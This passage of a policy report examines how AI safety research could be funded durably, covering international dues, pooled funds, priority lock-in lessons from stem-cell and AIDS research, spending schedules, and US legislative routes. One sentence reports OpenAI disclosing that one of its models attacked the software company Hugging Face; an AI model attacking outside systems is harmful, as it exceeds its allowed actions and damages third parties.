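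The members' goal of funding 50% of the budget from dues is now much harder to reach. Dues for 2026 come to about $537 million without the United States and $693 million with it, according to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. Without the United States, dues would supply about $1.07 billion over two years, or 26% of the $4.2 billion budget. To reach half, or $2.1 billion, the remaining members would have to raise their dues by about 40% in each of the next two budgets, twice the increases they have accepted so far. China, whose dues are now the largest, opposed the last increase.

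WHO could also bring assessed dues closer to 50% of its budget by shrinking the budget. The same $1.07 billion in dues would have been only 20% of the original $5.3 billion budget. The assessed share is therefore a poor measure of financial health unless the total budget holds steady.

Even so, the latest increase in dues was worth more than the pledges governments made on the same day. *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* (Chakamba, 2025) reports that the increase added roughly $180 million over two years, or about $90 million a year, while the pledges added $170 million over four years, or $42.5 million a year.

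### CGIAR and the Montreal Protocol's fund

CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, charges no dues. Governments, development banks and charities such as the Gates Foundation give it around $900 million a year. Donors can give to a common pool for the whole research portfolio, to a particular programme, or to one centre for a single project. CGIAR's governing council, where donors hold most of the seats, can direct only the pooled money.

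This arrangement has lasted since 1971, so a research network can survive for decades on donations. But CGIAR's centres can lose money quickly. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), one of the network's main donors. CGIAR's maize and wheat centre in Mexico had received roughly 40% of its budget from USAID. By the formula above, the centre's other donors would have had to give about 67% more to fill the gap, and no treaty obliged them to give anything.

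The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has elements of both assessed dues and voluntary pledges. It pays developing countries to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer or, more recently, warm the climate. Every three years, an expert panel estimates what the work will cost. The countries in the treaty then negotiate a total, and the richer ones divide it using the UN scale. A committee with seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries approves the spending.

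The current refill is $965 million for 2024 to 2026, up from $540 million for the three years before. The fund began in 1991, and governments have refilled it 11 times since the first three-year budget. The main interruption came during the pandemic, when governments couldn't agree on a total for 2021 to 2023 and ran the fund on interim budgets until July 2022.

Refilling the fund every three years gives donors regular chances to reduce their support, but it also lets the fund grow when the work does. Matching the fund to the work has been easier for refrigerants than it would be for AI safety, because the expert panel can count the factories and appliances that need replacing and price the alternatives. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how much research it will take to make advanced AI safe, so the size of an AI fund would depend more on bargaining.

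### How international AI safety work is funded

None of the main international efforts on AI safety collects dues.

| Programme | Who pays | Sum announced | When the commitment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Each member pays for its own work | No common budget | No fixed date |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government, which provides the secretariat | No separate figure | No fixed date |
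| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN Secretariat and voluntary donors | No dues or guaranteed sum | First members' terms end in 2029 |
| Alignment Project | Governments, charities and AI companies | £27 million by February 2026 | When the grants run out |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | Just over $10 million in 2023 | When the money runs out |

The network began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members run joint tests and compare methods, but each relies on its own budget. CAISI's yearly appropriation and UK AISI's four-year plan therefore determine much of what the network can do.

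At its launch, members and a charity promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years. The United States offered $3.8 million through USAID, but the administration dismantled the agency within months, which put the pledge at risk.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks. Thirty-three countries and international organisations contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and the second came out in February 2026. Its secretariat is in UK AISI, so the other governments get a say in the report without paying a share of its core costs. This arrangement was quick to set up, but it also means a British minister could end the secretariat's funding without asking the other governments.

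The UN General Assembly created a separate panel of 40 scientists in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. The panel has no dues of its own, so it depends on staff and money from the UN, which can't collect all its existing dues. Voluntary donors could fill the gap, but because the panel judges evidence about AI, it would have to be careful about taking money from companies that sell AI.

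The Alignment Project comes closest to a pooled research fund. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included the Canadian government, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic. By February 2026, new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had helped raise the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about 21% of the total, so the project depends on OpenAI about as much as a fund using the UN scale would depend on the United States. If OpenAI gave nothing to a second fund of the same size, the other donors would have to give about 26% more. OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects.

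UK AISI reduces the risk of donor control by pooling the money and running the selection itself. But the project still can't plan beyond the sums it has received. Spread over three years, £27 million would provide £9 million a year, enough for nine grants of £1 million. A researcher who needed five years of support would depend on another round of pledges.

The industry's voluntary AI Safety Fund is smaller and has already had to change managers. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the grants until the institute closed in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum took over. Because the forum represents the companies, the fund is now less independent of the firms whose models its researchers may study. The initial sum was also small for companies of this size, at less than a tenth of what a 0.1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise in a year.

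### Proposals for a joint laboratory or fund

Several researchers want governments to go much further and build advanced AI in a shared institution. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the main proposals:

- **Joint AI Safety Laboratory.** Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only this laboratory train models with more than 10²³ computing operations. It would also study alignment. The treaty would ban everyone from training models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.
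- **Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC).** Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed this body in 2023. In a version by Miotti and Akash Wasil, it would have sole permission to train models above 10²⁴ operations.
- **International joint AI laboratory.** Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would send work there once its risks passed a "tolerable" level. They define that level by judgement instead of computing power.

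None of these proposals appears to specify what each country would owe. Their supporters have focused on who could build advanced AI and under what rules. The omission matters because a laboratory with a monopoly on advanced models would need far more money than a testing institute. The computing for a single training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, which is more than UK AISI spends in a year.

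In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that a European "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is roughly eight times what CERN's members now pay per year, because the new laboratory would develop powerful AI as well as make it safer.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would leave development with companies but require audits above a computing threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development that posed an unacceptable risk. This arrangement would be much cheaper than a joint laboratory. But if the institutes kept their present funding arrangements, one government could weaken the treaty by cutting the budget of the institute that audited its own companies. A shared fund for the audits would help prevent that.

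*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that governments set up companies to build and certify safeguards but not advanced AI. The UN, NATO or the G7 group of rich democracies could share the cost, and a charter would protect the companies from day-to-day politics. The proposal does not specify amounts or how to divide them, and a charter alone would not stop a government from withholding its money.

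A modest research programme would be easier to fund. If CERN's members funded $100 million a year of AI safety research in proportion to their 2026 shares, Germany would owe $20.4 million, Britain $15.1 million (about £11 million, less than a fifth of UK AISI's budget) and Estonia about $168,000. If Britain left, the other members would pay about 18% more, which is manageable at this scale.

That group would exclude the United States and China, where most leading developers are based. Its researchers, like those using a state-owned cluster, would mostly have to study models with public weights.

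Including the United States would improve access but make the fund more fragile, and how fragile would depend on the formula for dues. Governments could justify basing dues on the size of each country's AI industry, since those industries create the risk. But if the United States then owed 80% of the total, its departure would force the other members to pay five times as much to maintain the budget. A formula based on national income, with a ceiling of perhaps 20%, would charge the United States less than its share of the risk but allow the fund to survive its departure.

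The founders could copy several other terms from CERN. Members there pay only for the programmes they join, so a government that objected to cyberattack tests could still fund work on alignment. A long notice period and a charge for late joiners would discourage sudden exits. The treaty would also need a reserve, since members can stay without paying, as some have at the IAEA.

CERN's rule on publication would be harder to copy. CERN has to make its results generally available and can't do work for military purposes. A laboratory that tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to keep some results secret, and its member governments would need to agree in advance on who could see them. Governments may be reluctant to pay for tests whose results go only to their rivals, or to share results that could help those rivals build weapons.

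## How durable funding can lock in old priorities

CERN's member states have funded particle physics under its treaty since the 1950s, and they still want that research. In a field that changes faster, secure funding can lead to priority lock-in, the continued funding of a research aim after the field's needs have changed. The size of this risk depends on what the law keeps fixed.

### The total, the topic and the recipient

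A government can commit to an amount of funding, a research topic or an institution without committing to the others. For example, a law could provide $100 million a year for ten years, let a board choose new topics every two years, and open every grant to competition. This would secure the field's budget without permanently committing money to any topic or laboratory.

| Programme | Total | Topic | Recipient |
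|---|---|---|---|
| California's stem-cell institute, 2004 | $3 billion in bonds | Stem cells, with an exception for other vital research | Institutions in California |
| AIDS research at NIH until 2015 | About 10% of NIH's budget | AIDS | Mostly open competition |
| UK AISI's four-year plan | £60 million a year | Broad | UK AISI |
| Proposition 38 | $8.4 billion in bonds | Immunology | One institute for half the money |

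Proposition 38 is the most rigid of the four, because it fixes the total, the topic and, for half the money, the recipient.

### Stem cells after 2007

California's voters created CIRM, the state's stem-cell institute, mainly to fund embryonic research that the federal government wouldn't. Embryonic stem cells were valuable because they can develop into any tissue. In August 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto announced that it had given ordinary mouse cells a similar ability. Teams in Japan and Wisconsin did the same with human cells in November 2007, a month after California sold its first regular bonds for CIRM. In March 2009, President Obama lifted the main federal restrictions on embryonic research. Both original reasons for the institute had weakened before it had awarded half of its $3 billion.

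CIRM's grants followed the science fairly quickly. In October 2009 it awarded about $230 million to 14 teams developing treatments, and only four of them used embryonic cells. In 2013 it committed $32 million to a bank of reprogrammed cells from about 3,000 people. The 2004 measure allowed this because it covered adult cells as well as embryonic ones. It also let CIRM pay for other medical research if two-thirds of the group reviewing grants considered the opportunity vital.

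This is encouraging, but it was a fairly easy test. Reprogrammed cells behave much like embryonic ones, so a laboratory could switch without replacing most of its skills or equipment. The total funding also stayed the same. Nobody had to decide in 2009 whether stem cell research still deserved $3 billion of state money when federal grants became available again, and voters didn't face a similar question until 2020.

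### The 10% rule for AIDS research

Congress began earmarking money for AIDS within NIH's regular budget in 1986, according to the National Academies' *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). In the early 1990s, Congress and NIH informally agreed that AIDS research funding should grow at the same rate as the agency's total budget. This kept AIDS research at about 10% of the budget, or $3 billion by 2015. When the arrangement began, patients survived for less than a year on average, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. By 2015, people who started treatment promptly and stayed on it could live almost normal lives.

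Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research* reports that each NIH institute had to spend its AIDS allocation every year, so some stretched the definition of AIDS research and others relaxed their quality standards. Some scientists didn't know that their grants came from AIDS money.

In August 2015, NIH's director announced new priorities for AIDS research, including vaccines, better treatments and a cure (Collins, 2015, *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic*). The agency applied them to all its AIDS awards for fiscal 2016. It reviewed the grants due for renewal that year and rated 242 of 832 external grants as low priority, along with 26 of 56 projects in its own laboratories. The low-priority work included basic studies of immunity and of other infections with no direct link to HIV. In December, NIH ended the 10% rule.

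The low-priority external grants were worth $65 million, about 2% of AIDS research spending. NIH moved that money into a common pool, and its institutes had to compete for it under the new priorities. This changed the topics without cutting total AIDS spending, which stayed at about $3 billion in fiscal 2016, according to KFF's *NIH AIDS Research Budget To Remain About $3B In FY16*. NIH could have done this years earlier, because the 10% rule didn't specify which AIDS research to fund.

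NIH also made it harder to relabel other work as AIDS research. *Update on the Office of AIDS Research* (Eisinger, 2015) set out a scale for projects that were only partly about AIDS. A project with less than 10% AIDS content could get no AIDS money, while one with 26% to 50% could get half its cost. The scale reduced the problem but did not end it, because a $1 million project that was 30% about AIDS could still get $500,000 from the AIDS budget.

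Yearly budgets don't prevent lock-in either. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* compared NIH's spending with the harm each disease caused in the United States. The match was no better than ten years earlier, and AIDS, breast cancer and diabetes still received more than their burden predicted. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* left HIV out and still found only weak links over more than 20 years. Burden isn't the only good reason to study a disease, since some diseases offer better scientific opportunities. But Congress voted on NIH's budget throughout this period, and the votes did little to bring spending closer to disease burden.

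### What it costs to move a scientist

Even a fund that can choose its topics freely has to persuade researchers to work on them. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money this takes. NIH sometimes requests research on a narrow topic and sets aside $2 million to $3 million for it. Myers used software to score how similar each request was to scientists' earlier publications, then looked at who applied. From those choices, he estimated how scientists weighed the money against the distance from their past work, accounting for how many competitors they expected.

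NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to move scientists by one standard deviation on the similarity scale, which is a fairly small change of topic. In an example from Myers's appendix, a virologist has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The virologist would need the fourfold increase to choose the HIV-related project over the dengue project.

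In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that changing a scientist's work by 30% costs roughly $4 million, much more than any of NIH's common grants provides. He also compared winners of the targeted grants with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had a lower chance of winning because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more and stayed closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

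However, Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, and that this might more than make up for the extra cost.

If the fourfold figure held for AI safety, redirecting researchers would be expensive. Suppose a programme offers $200,000 grants and funds 20% of applicants, for an expected $40,000 per application. To quadruple that, it could either raise the grants to $800,000 or fund 80% of applicants. The figure for AI may well be lower. Myers studied biomedical scientists, whose laboratories often contain single instruments worth more than $100,000, while many AI researchers can change topics and keep the same computers. Supporting doctoral students, who haven't specialised yet, would probably be cheaper still.

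### How quickly AI safety research changes

AI safety researchers study systems that other people keep replacing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By then, it had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

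In June, Anthropic estimated that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, which would make them eight times as long after a year. If METR built a new set of tasks that could measure time horizons up to 128 hours, models could exceed that limit in about a year. The longest tasks would each take a person more than three working weeks, so each new set would also cost more to build. A five-year grant to maintain a particular test could easily outlast the test's usefulness.

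Safety research may also need a different kind of spending over time. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems working as automated researchers had mitigated all ten alignment failures they were given. If such systems can do much of the routine work, a research programme will need to spend relatively more on computing power and less on salaries. A law that reserved 70% of a fund for salaries would then keep needed money from experiments.

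Neither result shows that human safety researchers are becoming unnecessary. A time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, not how dangerous the model is. Anthropic was reporting on its own systems, and the automated researchers worked on failures that somebody had already identified. Their success doesn't show that they can find unknown failures, or that their fixes would hold in more capable models. People would also have to check the work, which could create new jobs as others disappeared.

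### Spending early or spending steadily

The pace of change also affects how quickly a fund should spend. An endowment with a 4% payout rate keeps most of its money for later decades. If the main risks from AI come within a few years, the endowment will spend too little while research can still help and have a large balance left afterward.

The table compares four ways to spend $2.5 billion, assuming returns of 4% a year above inflation.

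| Plan | Yearly spending | Spent in the first five years | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent endowment | $100 million | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Spend over 20 years | $184 million | $0.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Spend over 10 years | $308 million | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Spend over 5 years | $562 million | $2.8 billion | Nothing |

Which plan is better depends on how soon the danger is likely to come. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the critical period arrives, after which further research is too late. The first year's spending counts in full, the second year's has an 80% chance of being in time, the third year's 64%, and so on. On average, the permanent endowment would then provide $500 million of research in time, and the five-year fund about $1.9 billion. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the permanent endowment does better, with $5 billion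 against $2.7 billion. The two plans are equal when the yearly chance is just under 4%, close to the fund's rate of return.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes a more detailed case for acting early, though the model concerns computing power rather than public money. The model covers about 18 months at one AI company, from when AI can automate coding until it outperforms top experts. The company starts with 50% of its chips on making models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and caps the loss to customers from safety research at 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the period.

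If the company gave safety a constant share of about 15% of its chips, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 58%. If it started with more than a third of its chips on safety and gradually reduced the share to 5%, the chance would fall to 51%, with the same loss to customers as the constant share. Early safety work helps more because it lowers the risk at every later stage. It also takes less from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that point.

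In Gan's calculations, the advice to put safety first could reverse only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period, which good automated researchers might make happen. The risk figures are assumptions, and the main version of the model also assumes that early findings are just as useful for more capable AI systems. If early findings become outdated quickly, spending early is less attractive.

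The argument for steadier funding is that funding can grow faster than the research field it supports. A company can move chips to safety work almost at once, but a new researcher usually needs about five years to earn a doctorate. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US infectious-disease institute received $1.7 billion for biodefence research within about a year, and it struggled to fit so much new work into its existing programme. If the supply of good AI safety proposals is similarly limited, a fund that spends five times as much won't get five times as much useful research.

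Short-term funding can also damage research teams when it ends. Tham (2020) studied NIH laboratories whose grant renewals were delayed. In the two years around the delay, these laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by reducing payroll. If a five-year fund ran out and wasn't replaced, many AI safety groups could face similar cuts at once.

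Forecasts of when AI might become dangerous differ by decades, so a government could reasonably divide its money. It could put $1.36 billion of the $2.5 billion into the 20-year fund described earlier, which pays $100 million a year, and spread the other $1.14 billion over the first five years, adding about $256 million a year. The programme could then spend about $356 million a year for five years and $100 million a year for the following 15, although it would need to prepare researchers for the drop.

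### Keeping the money while changing the research

A broad mandate is the simplest protection against lock-in. CIRM could start funding work on reprogrammed cells because the law let it fund more than embryonic research. A mandate for AI safety could cover the whole field, without naming a method, a type of model or a fixed division between salaries and computing. But broad wording makes it easier to relabel other work to fit, as happened with AIDS research. Letting the fund carry some money into the next year would reduce the pressure to approve weak projects to use up the budget.

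An unallocated reserve lets a fund respond sooner. If a fund spends $100 million a year on three-year grants with start dates staggered evenly, about $33 million becomes available for new grants each year. If it kept $20 million of that budget for projects of one year or less, it could redirect about $47 million a year. The fund should spend the reserve within the year so that a large balance doesn't build up.

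Scheduled reviews would make the fund reconsider its topics before they were badly out of date. NIH's 2015 review worked because low-priority projects lost access to AIDS money, but it came more than 20 years after the 10% rule began. Australia's medical research fund lists new priorities every two years. At the pace Anthropic estimated, AI time horizons would become 64 times as long in two years, so an AI safety fund should probably review its topics every year. Grants could still run for three years to give researchers time to finish.

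End dates force a decision, but they can end useful work along with outdated work. Switzerland abolished its dedicated funding scheme for HIV research in 2004. *How funding structures for HIV/AIDS research shape outputs and utilization* found that public funding for social science research on HIV fell from about 1.2 million Swiss francs a year to 0.3 million, even though HIV research as a whole received more money. Putting end dates on topics would be safer than putting one on the whole fund. If the board didn't renew a topic, that topic's money would go to other AI safety research.

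A spend-down fund also has an end date, but its money is set aside at the start and researchers know the schedule. It suits urgent work, such as building tests for the next few generations of models, but is a poor way to fund a permanent testing institute, which would need another source of money when the fund closed. To avoid sudden layoffs, the fund could stop awarding three-year grants three years before it closed.

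All these remedies give somebody the power to move money, and that person may use it to stop research for political reasons. *The Future of the HIV Response* reports that NIH terminated 191 HIV grants worth more than $200 million in the first half of 2025, and links the cuts to executive orders and other administration actions. An AI safety fund could let its board redirect money only when a grant ended, unless the researcher had broken the grant's terms. The board would then need up to three years to leave an outdated topic completely, but a minister couldn't use a change of priorities to stop a study halfway through.

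## Which mechanisms could pass, and who would have to agree

Different people would have to approve each mechanism, and the most durable designs are often the hardest to enact. In the table, "60 in the Senate" means the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills.

| Mechanism | Who decides | Votes needed | Who pays | Who gains | Nearest enacted precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for CAISI | Congress and the president | House majority, 60 in the Senate | Nobody until Congress appropriates money | CAISI, which gets a legal mandate | CHIPS and Science Act |
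| Larger or advance appropriation | Congress and the president | House majority, 60 in the Senate | Federal taxpayers | CAISI and researchers it funds | Advance funding for veterans' medical care |
| Compulsory federal fee | Congress and the president | House majority, 60 in the Senate | Large developers | CAISI | Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees |
| Federal levy with automatic spending | Congress and the president | House majority, simple Senate majority if it fits reconciliation | AI companies and their customers | Safety researchers | PCORI's charge on health insurance |
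| Federal endowment | Congress and the president | House majority, usually 60 in the Senate | Federal taxpayers, or AI companies that give stock | The foundation and its grant recipients | Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research |
| State fee | Legislature and governor | In New York, a majority of each chamber | Large developers | The state's oversight office | RAISE Act |
| State research bond | Legislature and voters, or voters alone | In California, two-thirds of each chamber and a majority of voters, or a majority for a citizens' initiative | State taxpayers, for decades | Universities and institutes in the state | Proposition 38 |
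| State-owned computing | Legislature and governor | In California, a majority for a budget item | State taxpayers | University researchers | Empire AI |
| British levy | Ministers and Parliament | Majority in the House of Commons | AI companies selling in Britain | UK AISI and universities | Gambling levy |
| International dues | Each member government | For a US treaty, two-thirds of senators present, then yearly appropriations | Taxpayers in every member country | A shared laboratory or grant fund | CERN |

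Five of the ten mechanisms in the table require the president's signature. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January 2027. They will need four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

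### Support for CAISI and opposition to new rules

President Trump objects to new rules for AI companies much more clearly than to spending on AI testing. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), he argued in September 2026 that the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules. Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers the companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, and its reported terms include no money for public research.

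The administration has been friendlier to CAISI. Its budget request would more than double the centre's funding, and its science adviser told Congress that CAISI could use more resources. The House science committee approved the CAISI bill unanimously. FedScoop reported that Obernolte argued at the July hearing that the centre's work was urgent, citing OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked the software company Hugging Face.

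An appropriation for CAISI can also pass as part of a larger spending bill. Congress must pass spending bills to keep the government open, and a president is unlikely to veto one over an extra $20 million or even $90 million for a testing office. But negotiators can also easily drop a sum that small, because few voters would notice.

Senate Democrats have promised an ambitious AI agenda for January that could include safety standards, monitoring and research, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the House, more than two dozen members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. These are better signs than CAISI had a year ago. But CAISI's appropriation has stayed at $10 million, even though a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards.

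### What budget reconciliation would allow

Reconciliation avoids the need for 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. In it, they direct particular committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The committees write those changes, and the budget committees combine them into one bill. Senate debate on the bill is limited to 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass it. The president can still veto it.

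The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. A senator can object to a provision that doesn't change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. A senator can also object to a provision that would add to deficits after the period the bill covers, usually ten years, unless other provisions in the same title offset the cost. The Senate parliamentarian advises on each objection. If the objection succeeds, supporters need 60 votes to keep the provision.

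The parliamentarian has not ruled on a levy for AI safety research, but the rule suggests how its parts would fare.

| Provision | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.1% charge on AI revenue | Allowed | It mainly raises money |
| An automatic $100 million a year for research | Allowed, with conditions | It is mandatory spending, but someone must offset its cost after the tenth year |
| A larger yearly appropriation for CAISI | Excluded | Reconciliation doesn't provide ordinary appropriations |
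| Compulsory testing of new models | Excluded | Any budget effect is incidental |
| The CAISI director's right to publish evaluations | Excluded | It has no real budget effect |
| An override of state AI laws | Excluded unless tied closely to federal money | Its main purpose is regulation |

A permanent research fund could fail the condition on automatic spending. Each committee normally writes its own title of the bill, so if the Finance Committee wrote the levy and the Commerce Committee wrote the spending, the spending title would add to later deficits even though the levy covered the full cost. Sponsors could avoid this by putting both parts in the Finance Committee's title or by ending the spending after ten years. PCORI is a partial precedent for the first option, because Congress placed its trust fund in the tax code, which the Finance Committee oversees.

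Reconciliation can therefore fund research but can't do much to protect its independence. If Congress passed a levy this way, it would need a second law, with 60 Senate votes, to give CAISI a firm legal mandate or the right to publish.

Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to lead the Finance Committee, is interested in taxing technology companies, and reconciliation would let the Senate pass such a tax with 51 votes. Trump would still have to sign it, which makes reconciliation less useful before 2029. An increase for CAISI in a regular spending bill needs 60 senators, but Trump is much more likely to sign it. Reconciliation would be more useful if one party held the White House and both chambers and wanted the levy.

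### How a federal law could cancel state fees

Congress can override state laws, a power known as preemption. The talks over frontier AI legislation have included preemption from the start, which could affect New York's fee.

By September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, it would also block states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Under another version, the Commerce Secretary would send government auditors to test companies' products. Those auditors would need a budget, but the reported terms don't include a source of funding.

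The talks stalled before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until the session between the election and January. In November, he said he hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, where he will no longer lead the Commerce Committee.

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

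That version might leave New York's fee provision in place but still cut off its revenue. The RAISE Act lets the state charge developers for the cost of administering the act, and most of that work concerns safety disclosures and incident reports. If federal law cancelled those duties, New York would have almost no costs left to bill. A court would also have to decide whether an obligation that New York enacted before the federal law counts as "new".

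The fee would be much safer under Trahan's revised outline, released on November 19, which would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand. As long as New York's duties survived, there would still be a cost to administer them. Politico has reported that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Losing him would make it harder to find the four Republican votes needed in the Senate.

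In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a reconciliation bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Sponsors had tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule. A House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it.

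Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. An executive order can't repeal New York's fee, but a lawsuit or the threat of losing federal funds could discourage other states from copying it. The White House also intervenes directly in state debates. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring AI safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

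A compromise in Washington could easily make funding less durable. Democrats might accept an override of state laws in exchange for federal rules and a larger CAISI. If CAISI's larger budget came from yearly appropriations, funding that Congress must renew would replace a mandatory fee on companies. Lawmakers could avoid this by charging a federal fee for the duties the federal government takes over from the states.

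### What AI companies are willing to support

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, give it "sufficient funding", and let it make grants to universities and independent evaluators. It also recommends replacing state laws on frontier risks with one federal framework. It does not propose that developers pay a fee or levy for CAISI's work, though they would hire their own outside auditors.

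The details of OpenAI's plan would weaken developers' reasons to support such a fee. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a deadline set by law. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. Drug companies support the FDA's fees because a short-staffed agency delays their sales, but a short-staffed CAISI could not delay a release past the deadline. Without a deadline, though, an underfunded office could hold up harmless products for months.

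Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that the "extreme levels of inequality" he expects from AI would justify a more robust tax policy, according to Roll Call. In an October 2025 policy paper, Anthropic had listed taxes on computing power or token generation among ideas for responding to job losses, without endorsing them. Neither text reserves the revenue for safety research.

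Industry-funded political groups have concentrated on who should regulate AI. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours a single national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta has funded its own committees for state elections. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group to which Meta and Google belong, argues that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that figure comes from the association's assumption that faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue.

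These positions suggest that companies would accept a larger appropriation fairly readily, since taxpayers would cover it. Their response to a small compulsory fee is harder to predict. A company that wants national rules might accept the fee as a concession to get them.

### What voters have shown

In an exit poll for the November 2026 congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combines two subjects, so a voter worried about electricity bills would give the same answer as one worried about biological weapons. It also doesn't measure support for any kind of funding. A useful poll would specify the amount, the purpose and who would pay, for example a 0.1% charge on AI companies' revenue to fund independent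 safety research.

California's ballot offers more direct evidence about which funding measures voters will approve. Proposition 38, the medical research bond, passed, while Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, failed. KCLU's *California gives props a thumbs up...or down* listed the tax at 44.4% support in an early count. Support had risen to 47.2%, halving the margin, by the time the Associated Press called the result, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

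Voters approved a tax as well as borrowing that day. Proposition 3, which makes permanent a higher income tax on the state's top earners, passed by a wide margin. Mark Baldassare, who directs surveys at the Public Policy Institute of California, noted that most Californians in its poll wanted to tax the wealthy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple California ballot measures remain undecided as vote tally continues* (2026). Proposition 3 continued a tax that voters had known since 2012 and used it for schools, whereas Proposition 40 was new and opponents warned that billionaires would leave and take their income taxes with them.

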